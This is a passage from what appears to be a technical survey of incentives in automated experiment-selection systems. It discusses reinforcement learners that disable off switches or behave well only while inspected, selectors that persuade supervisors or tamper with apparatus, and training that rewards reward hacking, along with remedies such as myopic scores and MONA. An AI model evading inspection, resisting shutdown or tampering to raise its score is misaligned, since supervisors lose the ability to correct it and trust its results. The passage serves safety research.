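A longer horizon also changes what a selector would benefit from knowing. Suppose the laboratory's funder is equally likely to follow either of two rules. Under the savings rule, unspent money carries over, and the laboratory can afford the 5% instrument at the second step only if its first experiment was cheap. Under the spending rule, the funder renews the budget only if the laboratory has used it up. The first experiment can be an ordinary reading, which uses up the budget, or a cheap one with a 35% error rate.

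| First experiment | Total under the savings rule | Total under the spending rule | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap, 35% error | 0.726 | 0.066 | 0.396 |
| Ordinary, 20% error | 0.278 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

A campaign-level selector that isn't given the rule takes the ordinary reading, with an expected gain of 0.524 bits. If it were given the rule, it would choose the better experiment each time, and its expected gain would be 0.748 bits. The rule is therefore worth 0.224 bits, nearly as much as an ordinary reading, although it contains no information about the hypothesis. The rule is worth nothing to a greedy selector, because the ordinary reading always has the higher immediate gain.

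In the diagram, the renewal rule gains a path to the score through the budget and the second result. The same kind of path gives value of information to the supervisor's habits, the funder's preferences and the date of the next inspection. This does not mean that the selector can obtain these facts, but if its designs can include a search of the laboratory's email, a campaign-level selector may have a reason to run it that a greedy selector lacks.

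### Learners whose choices someone overrules

A supervisor can also replace the selector's choice with another, or with nothing. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses how reinforcement learners adapt to this. It extends the Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability of each action taking effect, given the state and the learner's whole policy. Because it depends on the whole policy, the function can represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

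A learner can respond to such overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where they constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off switch, which the paper calls an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering them, for instance by appearing easy to interpret when it is not, which is an adversarial policy incentive. In an experiment the paper cites, a learner produced inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

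Which of these incentives a learner has depends on how it values what comes next. Q-learning values each step by the best available next action, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to the policy that would be optimal without overrides, so it has neither incentive. Sarsa, a related method, values each step by the learner's own next action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy selects, so it ignores overrides too. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took effect, so it accounts for future overrides but not the present one, and has only the state incentive. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, have both incentives.

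Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does, even though it learns about the policy it is currently following. This counts against earlier researchers' suggestion that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it learns about its current policy.

The paper tests all four methods in a small environment where the learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but slips into the other task 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more. If the learner enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives −3. The last column follows from these rewards and the slip rate.

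| Learner | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. None learned to choose the real task and complete it honestly, which would have earned an average reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies learned to behave well under inspection and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

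A learner that ignores overrides can also fail to avoid harmful changes to its actions. In a grid world with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two methods disabled it. In a second grid world, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the learner's later actions partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two methods avoided it. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, which means recording the action the learner intended instead of the one that took effect.

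This choice of record could determine whether an experiment selector tries to persuade its supervisor. Suppose the selector may always request the better instrument, but the supervisor replaces the request with "do nothing" unless permission is in place. If the log records "do nothing" as the executed design, a selector that learns as Q-learning does will plan as though every request took effect. It expects 0.770 bits from an ordinary reading followed by the better instrument, and 0.714 from persuasion followed by the better instrument, so it doesn't try persuasion. With permission at 0.3, its plan actually yields 0.426 bits, which is 0.217 less than persuasion would. If the log instead records a request for the better instrument that returned no data, the selector can treat the refusal as part of how the laboratory works and learn that permission is worth having.

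The convergence proof also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, and a supervisor who always blocks the same experiment prevents that. A selector that ignores overrides keeps requesting experiments, so the laboratory's safety depends on the supervisor being able to refuse them.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which an instruction to stop protects the person who gives it. Their shutdown problem has two decisions by the system, connected by the path

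first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

Shutdown is a separate node from the second decision because a system may choose to stop and still fail to, for example if it has already handed its work to other programs. The utility is the human's, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if someone intervenes to make the request "shut down", the system and any subagents shut down with probability 1.
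- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that continuing is worse for them than stopping. Requesting it more often is allowed.
- **Caution:** the human's expected utility would be at least 0 if the system shut down.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human says "stop" and an obedient system stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well on average as always shutting down, which caution requires to have an expected utility of at least 0.

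The paper's main example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. One of its possible policies manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user requests. The paper classes this policy as shutdown aligned because it shuts down whenever the user would benefit from that. The policy's behaviour depends entirely on the instruction, but it is not obedient. If the user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, the policy would give them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every such change in values that leaves the human vigilant.

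An information score doesn't include obedience, vigilance or caution, so a laboratory would have to add these conditions. Obedience requires that stopping the selector also stops queued jobs, robots and any analysis program that can order more experiments. Vigilance requires the supervisor to know enough about the planned designs to recognise a harmful one, which rules out forged readings that hide a problem. Caution rules out designs that make the selector indispensable, such as a trial whose patients would suffer if it ended abruptly.

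Carey and Everitt also examine algorithms that might meet the conditions. One of them, utility indifference, compensates a system for being told to stop, so that it gains nothing by preventing the instruction. In its first decision, such a system plans as though the instruction will never come, so a selector of this kind could start a run that nobody can stop.

Causal indifference evaluates a system by its score if nobody tells it to stop, plus a penalty if it would keep running when told to stop. It ignores the system's influence on whether it is told to stop. A campaign testing a yes-or-no hypothesis with probability 1/2 can yield at most 1 bit under a correct model, so a penalty above 1 bit deters a selector from starting a run that it certainly could not stop. If the run had only a 1% chance of being unstoppable, the penalty might have to exceed 100 bits. Even with a penalty that large,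 the selector has no incentive to keep the supervisor well informed. The paper's guarantee for this method assumes that the resulting policies are cautious and ensure vigilance.

Another approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers the human's values from their behaviour and acts on those values. Such a system can disregard an instruction if its initial assumptions about the values are wrong, or if the human is not fully rational.

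The paper's algorithm maximises an ordinary score subject to all three conditions. A selector could use expected information gain as that score. However, vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could maximise it directly and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects and using other AI systems to debate the merits of a plan. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. In a laboratory, for example, someone has to decide in advance whether stopping an experiment means switching off the incubator or keeping the samples alive.

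## Selectors that are trained or that sample

The diagrams so far describe rules for choosing experiments. The program that a laboratory runs to carry out such a rule can have incentives that a diagram of the rule leaves out. These incentives can depend on how long a single "experiment" is, how the program learned to choose, and whether it takes the best design or draws one at random.

### How long one experiment lasts

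A greedy selector ignores everything after the current experiment, so its incentives depend on what the laboratory counts as one experiment. Suppose each design is a month-long protocol. One spends two weeks persuading the supervisor and then uses the better instrument if the supervisor agrees, as in the earlier permission example. Scored as a single experiment, it is worth 0.642 bits. Another starts with an ordinary reading, moves to the better instrument only if the supervisor agrees without persuasion, and is worth 0.426 bits. The greedy selector now chooses the protocol with persuasion, although it still looks only one experiment ahead.

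The one-step diagram is still correct, but the supervisor's permission is now part of the apparatus state. The graph always admitted a control incentive on the apparatus state. Permission was previously not part of that state because each design was short, and the graph does not represent the length of a design.

When a menu mixes short and long designs, a greedy selector favours the long ones, because an extra reading never lowers the expected information under a correct model. The laboratory could correct for this by dividing each score by the number of steps in the design. An ordinary reading then scores 0.278 bits per step and two readings score 0.230, but the persuasion protocol scores 0.321, so the selector still persuades. Calibrating the instrument and then using it scores 0.357, so the correction also keeps the useful long protocols.

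The format of a design limits how much it can specify. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) describes a selector whose designs each set one variable to a value between −5 and 5, so no single design can specify a campaign. If designs are free text or robot code, one design can contain a whole campaign, and the diagram then needs a separate node for each lasting thing that the protocol can change.

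### Policies trained on the whole series

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network on simulated campaigns before the real one begins. During the real campaign, the network takes the history so far and returns the next design. It does this without calculating a score, so an observer might mistake it for a one-step selector. Its incentives come from the training objective, which covers the whole campaign.

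The total information is too expensive to compute exactly, so the training maximises a lower bound on it:

E[ log₂ ( p(hₙ | θ₀, π) / average of p(hₙ | θ, π) over θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_L ) ].

Here θ₀ is the simulated truth, hₙ is the full history it produces under the policy π, and θ₁ to θ_L are L comparison targets drawn from the prior. The score is high when the history is much more probable under θ₀ than under the comparison targets. For one reading from the laboratory's usual instrument, the bound is 0.139 bits with one comparison target and 0.210 bits with three, and it approaches the true value of 0.278 bits as L grows.

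Because hₙ contains every result, training credits the first design with whatever it makes possible later. The diagram that treats the whole policy as a single decision matches this setup, and it admits a control incentive on permission. *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) rewards each experiment for the amount it adds to the bound. As in Shen and Huan's comparison, rewarding each step doesn't make the designer greedy.

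The simulator also affects what a trained policy learns to influence. If the simulated laboratory always provides the better instrument at the second step, the network learns to take an ordinary reading and then request the better instrument, as the earlier selector that ignored refusals did. It doesn't learn to persuade anyone, because persuasion in the simulator uses up a step and gains nothing. Persuasion becomes worth learning if the developers add a realistic supervisor to the simulator or continue the training on real campaigns. A trained selector therefore needs two diagrams, one of the laboratory to show what its designs can affect and one of the training environment to show what training could reward.

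ACE has the opposite mismatch. Cooper and Velasquez present it as a sequential policy and contrast it with greedy methods that treat each decision in isolation, but its training signal covers one step. The policy is a small language model that proposes interventions on a system of variables, and a second network, the learner, estimates how those variables affect one another. At each step:

1. The policy proposes four interventions.
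2. The program tries each one on a copy of the learner and scores it, mainly by how far the learner's prediction error falls. Small bonuses go to poorly understood variables and to rarely tried interventions.
3. The program runs the best of the four.
4. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the policy more likely to propose the best intervention and less likely to propose the worst.

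Cooper and Velasquez use comparisons because gains shrink as the learner improves, while the ranking of candidates remains meaningful. The ranking does not account for what an intervention makes possible later, so a diagram of this training signal has no path from a design through a carry-over variable to the preference.

The policy still learned useful behaviour. When a variable had several direct causes, the policy concentrated its interventions on them, which could look like planning to an outside observer. On a system of five variables, ACE's final error over five runs had a median of 0.61 and a mean of 0.92, while three simpler methods had means of 2.06 to 2.10 with the same number of episodes. The reported improvement of 70–71% compares ACE's median with the other methods' means. Comparing means with means gives an improvement of about 55%.

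Later experiments can also influence a one-step rule through its settings. Cooper and Velasquez checked the sizes of their two bonuses with a grid search over sixteen combinations on a held-out system. A bonus for variety helps mostly in later experiments. If developers choose such settings by the results of whole campaigns, the search has a longer horizon than the rule it adjusts.

### An outer loop around a short-sighted learner

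*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how far a search of this kind can change a learner's behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in its own future data. An incentive for it is present if causing the change would improve the program's performance. The incentive is hidden if the program would not learn to act on it at more than chance levels, even with unlimited capacity and training. A control incentive in an influence diagram corresponds to an incentive being present, because it concerns whether there is something to gain. Whether the incentive stays hidden depends on the learning algorithm.

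The experiments put an outer learning process around an inner one. The inner process trained each learner to do well only at the current step. The outer process was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

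In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error.

In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

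| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. The average reward is 0 under constant cooperation and −1/2 under constant defection, but a learner that counts only the current reward should defect.

Without the outer loop, the learners almost always acted short-sightedly, as they were trained to. Adding the loop did not change the inner objective, but the learners then often gave up current performance for later gains. They did this more when the population was large and the interval was short.

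A longer horizon does not fully explain the cooperation, because the outer loop compared learners only on the last step of each interval, and cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward and gets copied.

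Two further experiments separated these explanations. In the first, an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over each interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as the horizon explanation predicts. The second used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. When the learners started with one invented memory of defecting after a defection and began as though they had just cooperated, 10 of 30 came to cooperate most of the time. Without this hand-set start, the learners always ended up defecting.

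The Q-learning result depends on the learner not seeing its previous move. It averages the rewards that followed each action, whatever the previous move was. When it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns a high reward, so the estimate for defection rises and the learner switches to defecting. Its previous move is then usually a defection, which lowers the reward, so the estimate falls and it switches back. In the runs that ended in cooperation, both estimates stayed near −0.07. The result is compatible with Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning ignores a supervisor's overrides, because that proof assumes the learner sees the full state.

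Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and faster, and changed the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it.

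Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner receives the benefit of its investment. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, although with ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It did not noticeably reduce the changes in the recommender's users. They consider swapping unsuitable for the recommender because the copies diverge and then require different behaviour.

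The evolution strategies that Langlois and Everitt tested in 2021 are evidence of the same effect, since they also select among complete policies and learned to behave well only when inspected.

For an experiment selector, the outer loop adds a decision above the one that picks designs:

outer loop's choice → selector's settings → first design → permission → second result → comparison score.

Suppose a laboratory runs twenty learned selectors on separate two-step campaigns and regularly replaces the four worst with copies of the four best. If it compares total information, a selector that happens to persuade its supervisor averages 0.642 bits and one that takes an ordinary reading first averages 0.426. Comparing only the last step favours persuasion even more, by 0.642 bits to 0.148, because it counts the benefit of persuasion, which arrives in that step, but not the earlier reading given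 up for it.

The outer loop can select only among behaviours that occur. If every selector calculates the greedy rule exactly, none of them persuades anyone, but their settings may still differ. A comparison based on the belief register's own entropy would then favour a selector whose assumed error rate for its instrument is too low. A person makes the same comparison by hand when they keep whichever version reported the best results for the month.

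### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training rule that would exclude such comparisons. The paper develops the core of Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed dataset. Training may reward the predictor for coming closer to the correct Bayesian answer, but the objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not reward or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have once people use them. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects.

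Consequence-invariance formalises this rule using relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If someone will toss a fair coin after the predictor goes into use, swapping heads and tails is one such relabelling. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling both the pre-update and post-update predictors does not change the update's probability. A process that favoured predictors whose use led to heads would fail this test, because the swap would make it favour tails.

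The paper illustrates the effect with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, and is more likely to move up when the published forecast is "up". The example is symmetric about 0, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down equally hard at −3. It cannot steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, because that would require an upward push at both 3 and −3. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, and that consequence-invariance is hard to certify from a system's behaviour alone.

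Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem also covers predictors that have not fully converged. It groups predictors by training loss and bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous one. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They expect this factor to be small when training does not reward consequences, but say that neither number can be directly computed in practice. An outer loop like the one in the 2020 experiments could make the factor large, since it would copy the predictors whose effects it favoured.

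The paper adds that training does not reward attempts to manipulate future data collection, because the current run uses a fixed dataset. This follows within one run. If a predictor's forecasts lead the laboratory to cancel an awkward experiment, the predictor's training loss stays the same, because the data that determine the loss were complete before anyone asked for a forecast.

### When the selector chooses the next dataset

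An experiment selector built on such a predictor adds a cycle around the training run:

dataset → predictor → selector's choice → result → larger dataset → next predictor.

The 2026 proposal allows observations made after the predictor goes into use to be added to a larger dataset for a later run. It places any agency in separate software around the predictor and requires that software's selection criteria to be explicit and audited. Its guarantees do not cover the safety of agentic software built on the predictor.

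The selector is part of that surrounding software and has its own score. A campaign-level selector that plans the two-step permission example with a perfectly honest predictor will still persuade the supervisor, and honest forecasts about people make this plan more reliable. However, honest forecasts remove the gain from forging a result that the selector's own register reads, as any correct shared model does.

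A second incentive can arise between training runs. Suppose the laboratory trains several predictors, lets each guide a selector for a month, and bases the next generation on the predictor whose campaign ended with the least reported uncertainty. Each run has a fixed dataset, but the comparison rewards predictors for their influence on the data. It also rewards overconfidence, which the training objective would penalise. To remove this incentive, the ban on selecting by consequences has to apply to the whole sequence of runs, including the decisions people make between them.

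The way the selector chooses new data can also affect what the next predictor infers from them. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody selects data to give the resulting predictor a particular effect, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis. A selector that seeks information is not an attack, but the dataset still depends on its choices. Their framework can represent this dependence because it has variables for which observation someone chose to make. If the selector relied on something missing from the record, such as the unblinded file in the earlier example, the next predictor's inferences can be wrong in the same way as the register's were.

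The framework also separates direct measurements from things people say. A volunteer's answer enters the dataset as that person's claim, with its source and date, while an instrument's reading enters as a factual observation. A forced "1" from an instrument would therefore enter as a factual observation too. The record "the instrument printed 1" would be true, but the next predictor could interpret it correctly only if the dataset also included the command that forced it.

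### Drawing designs at random

In their 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to sample experiments, because there are too many possible experiments to list. The generator would draw one at random, with a probability that rises with the experiment's information gain, so it wouldn't always choose the most informative one. It would use the methods of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects according to a reward. People would then perform or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data.

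A second network would estimate the information gain, which is the generator's reward. To make a training example for it, the system would:

1. draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator;
2. draw a theory from the Scientist AI's current beliefs;
3. draw an outcome that the theory predicts for that experiment;
4. compute the logarithm of a probability ratio from the formula for mutual information.

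A network that learns the average of these logarithms estimates the expected information gain by the second of the two routes described at the start. The reward covers one experiment, so this generator is a one-step selector unless its experiments are long protocols.

The definition of a control incentive assumes an optimal policy, but a generator that spreads its choices over many designs does not maximise expected information gain. The path criterion still shows which variables could affect the gain, but not how often the generator would use them, which has to be calculated.

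Suppose there are 1,000 designs. Of these, 999 are honest readings with a computed gain of 0.278 bits each, and one tampers with the apparatus for a computed gain of 0.714. Let the probability of each design be proportional to its gain raised to some power k. The chance of drawing the tampering design is then

0.714ᵏ / (0.714ᵏ + 999 × 0.278ᵏ).

| Rule for choosing | Chance of tampering | Average computed gain in bits |
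| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to gain (k = 1) | 0.26% | 0.279 |
| k = 2 | 0.65% | 0.281 |
| k = 5 | 10% | 0.322 |
| k = 10 | 92.5% | 0.681 |
| Always the highest gain | 100% | 0.714 |

The chance passes one half when k is about 7.3. All five rules fit the same diagram. The first four also fit the description "probability rises with information gain", and the proposal does not specify how steeply it rises. Bengio and colleagues mention, in a passage about generating explanations, that changing a GFlowNet's "temperature", which controls how strongly it favours high rewards, can turn it into an approximate optimiser. A laboratory that made the same change to get more informative experiments would also draw the tampering design more often.

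No setting of k separates tampering from honest improvement. If a recalibration that also scored 0.714 bits replaced one of the 999 ordinary readings, the generator would draw the recalibration and the tampering design equally often, each about 48% of the time at k = 10. At k = 1, it would rarely draw either, so it would be safer but would seldom recalibrate.

A small chance of tampering on each draw adds up over a long campaign. At k = 1, if the same designs were available every time, the generator would have a 50% chance of tampering at least once within about 270 draws.

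The chance of tampering also depends on how many versions of each design the generator can produce. Suppose the generator treats 100 ways of writing the tampering design as separate designs, while each of the 999 honest designs has only one version. The chance of tampering at k = 1 then rises from 0.26% to 20%. These duplicates would not affect a selector that always took the highest gain, since it would tamper in either case.

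People can also undo the effect of sampling by drawing several designs and running the best one. ACE makes this kind of choice when it proposes four interventions and runs the highest-scoring one. With the k = 1 generator, the tampering design would be the best of four draws 1.0% of the time, the best of 100 draws 23% of the time, and the best of 1,000 draws 92% of the time. The last figure is almost the same as for a single draw at k = 10.

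All these figures assume that the tampering design keeps its computed gain of 0.714 bits. The 2025 proposal would exclude tampering from the experiment the system imagines when it calculates the gain, and would also use the Scientist AI to screen out dangerous or unethical designs. If the exclusion reduced the tampering design's gain to zero, the generator would never draw it at any positive k. If the design worked by coercing a volunteer whose answers really became more accurate, it would keep its gain until someone classified coercion as tampering.

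## Removing later experiments from the score

A campaign-level selector can gain by influencing permission, budgets and later instruments because later results count towards its score. The obvious change is to stop counting them. Each choice is then scored only on the information from its own experiment, even though the laboratory goes on to run others.

### The edit, path by path

In the two-experiment diagram, a single score measures the fall in the register's entropy over both experiments. By the chain rule, this is the sum of two gains, one for each result. Showing them separately takes two copies of the belief register, and the first experiment's apparatus returns to the diagram as well:

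- first decision → present apparatus → first result → first register → first gain
- second result → second register → second gain
- first register → second register
- first register → second gain

The edit removes the second gain from the first decision's score but keeps it in the second's. For the first decision, the second gain is now an ordinary node rather than a utility node, so a path that ends there no longer supports a control incentive.

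| Node | Path from the first decision | Control incentive after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later apparatus | first decision → later apparatus → second result → second register | not admitted |
| Budget | first decision → budget → second decision → second result → second register | not admitted |
| Permission | first decision → permission → second decision → second result → second register | not admitted |
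| Continuation | first decision → first result → continuation → second result → second register | not admitted |
| Present apparatus | first decision → present apparatus → first result → first register → first gain | admitted |
| First result | first decision → first result → first register → first gain | admitted |
| First register | first decision → first register → first gain | admitted |

The path criterion of Everitt and colleagues now rules out the first four incentives, whatever the numbers. For example, a selector that forced a "1" in order to win over a funder would lose 0.278 bits and gain nothing. But a forgery that the register treats as genuine can still raise the score, because that gain arises within the first experiment.

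The edit works only if the laboratory computes the first gain before the second experiment starts. If it waits until the end of the month and reads a register that later results have updated, the second result lies on a path to the first gain, and the incentive on permission returns. Log scoring can cause the same problem if the laboratory scores the first experiment against an answer it expects from a later one, because the selector then has a reason to influence the later one. Training or comparing selectors on whole campaigns also puts the second gain back into the score, for the reason given in the previous section.

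A selector can leave later results out of the score and still take earlier ones into account. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) analyses a short-sighted approximation to information gain and finds that it sometimes fails because it counts information the experimenter already has as if it were new. A one-step selector avoids this mistake if it updates its register after every result.

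### Three weaker edits

Discounting multiplies the second gain by a weight below 1 but leaves it in the score. Whether a given weight prevents persuasion depends on how much the permission is worth. A weight of one half prevents it in the permission example. But if the instrument on offer made no errors, persuasion would score 0.450 bits at the same weight, compared with 0.386 for taking an ordinary reading first, so the selector would choose persuasion.

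A shorter horizon drops the gains past a certain point and counts the rest in full. Suppose a campaign has ten experiments and a two-experiment window, which covers the current experiment and the next. A decision then gains nothing from a permission that first matters two experiments later, but every decision except the last can still gain from one that matters in the next experiment.

A schedule fixed in advance prevents results from changing what the laboratory does next. If people have already decided that the second experiment will be a reading with the usual instrument, the selector chooses only the first. When its score covers both experiments, it still scores higher by calibrating, with 0.714 bits instead of 0.461. If the selector writes the whole schedule itself, an arrangement that *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* calls a static design, it can also schedule persuasion,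 like the batch selector described earlier.

| Edit | What it closes | A path it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | nothing | first decision → permission → second decision → second result → second register → second gain |
| Two-experiment window | paths that reach only the third and later gains | the same path, from each decision to the next gain |
| Fixed schedule | paths through the second decision | first decision → later apparatus → second result → second register → second gain |
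| Removing the later gain | every path through a carry-over variable | first decision → present apparatus → first result → first register → first gain |

### The price in information

In the earlier examples, a greedy selector loses 0.253 bits by never calibrating and 0.217 bits by never persuading. A laboratory would regret the first loss and might welcome the second, but removing later experiments from the score causes both. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which the best series sometimes starts with modest gains so that later measurements can reach larger ones, while a greedy rule never gives up an immediate gain for a larger one later.

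Greedy choice does well when experiments have diminishing returns, so that a reading adds less the more readings the laboratory already has. A function with this property is called submodular. Write y_A for the results of a set A of readings. If their errors are independent once the target is known, and no reading changes another, then

I(θ; y_A) = H(y_A) − Σ H(yᵢ | θ), summed over the readings i in A.

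The joint entropy H(y_A) has diminishing returns, because each result becomes easier to predict as others come in. The information is this entropy minus a fixed amount for each reading, so it has diminishing returns too. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses this property, called submodularity, to show that a greedy choice of L observations captures at least 1 − (1 − 1/L)ᴸ of the information in the best set of L. That is 75% for two observations, 65% for ten, and never less than 1 − 1/e (about 63%).

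This guarantee applies when the experimenter chooses all the observations before seeing any results. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the idea to adaptive policies, which use earlier results to choose each experiment. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from an experiment, given the results so far, never rises as more results arrive, whatever those results are. Golovin and Krause prove that a greedy policy is then competitive with the best adaptive one.

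Expected information gain can fail this condition even when errors are independent. At a starting probability of 0.9, an ordinary reading has an expected gain of 0.105 bits. If the result is "no", the probability falls to 0.69 and the expected gain of the next reading rises to 0.239 bits. The failure is larger when experiments complement each other. The sealed code in the earlier example has an expected gain of 0 bits alone and 1 bit after the assay. Carry-over variables also break the condition, since calibration raises the expected gain of a reading from 0.278 to 0.714 bits.

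These guarantees therefore tend to hold where a selector has little to set up in advance. In those cases, removing later experiments from the score barely reduces performance, but it also removes little incentive to set things up. The guarantees usually don't apply where a selector could gain a great deal through a later instrument or a permission.

Narrower results exist for particular problems. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives two sufficient conditions for greedy measurement to be exactly optimal, and notes that it is not optimal in general. One of the conditions requires the menu to include certain measurement directions. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) considers prediction error instead of information, and reports that, under a condition on the problem, choosing data to label one step at a time in Bayesian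 regression nearly matches planning all the labels together.

### A case where every first step is worth nothing

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, measure how badly greedy choice can do. They study environments whose next observation depends on the whole history through a machine with a limited number of internal states. Their opening example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner can never learn from past records whether lateness persists into the next period, because no shipments are sent on the route during that period. Sending a single shipment just after a late delivery would test whether it does.

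The researchers compared a greedy rule with an exhaustive search over whole sequences of actions. Each of the four simulated environments had two candidate models, and every possible first action had an expected information gain of exactly zero. The greedy rule therefore broke the tie by the order in which the program listed the actions, so the researchers ran it with the list in both orders. The table gives the probability that each experiment produces a history to which the two models assign different probabilities. In the two bandits, the experimenter repeatedly chooses between levers, called arms.

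| Environment | Length of sequence | Greedy | Greedy, order reversed | Exhaustive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-maze | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotating bandit | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Cheat bandit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotating maze | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the T-maze, one model remembers a cue and repeats it at the end, while the other shows left or right at random. The two-step experiment that compares them changes the odds with probability 1, but starting from even odds it gains 0.311 bits on average, not 1 bit.

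The experimenter learns nothing from the Cheat bandit until they pull two different arms in the right order. Neither pull has any value alone, so the greedy rule fails in both orders. In the maze, the greedy rule's success depends on luck.

Random choice sometimes makes up for this. Murjani and Patel found that their designed experiments did no better than uniformly random actions in the four environments. This is weak evidence for randomness, since the designed policy was uniformly random in three of them. In a separate series of corridors with the decisive test at the far end, each extra step roughly halved the chance that random actions would find the test. With five runs in a corridor of length two, the designed experiment produced odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the right model, compared with about 30 to 1 for random actions. At length eight, the designed experiment did as well as before,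 but random actions left the odds almost even.

A laboratory can easily recover short preparatory sequences by breaking ties at random, without putting later gains back in the score. Random tie-breaking may choose persuasion, but it does not favour persuasion over other steps worth 0 bits.

### Adding an overseer's judgement

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that keeps the one-step score and gets its foresight from people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The trained system chooses the action a that maximises

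r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. It has to come from prediction and must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the path criterion above. Ordinary reinforcement learning admits a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas MONA admits one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. MONA therefore removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, even if the overseer would never have noticed the undesired strategy.

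The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Both methods used the same feedback in the two language-model tasks.

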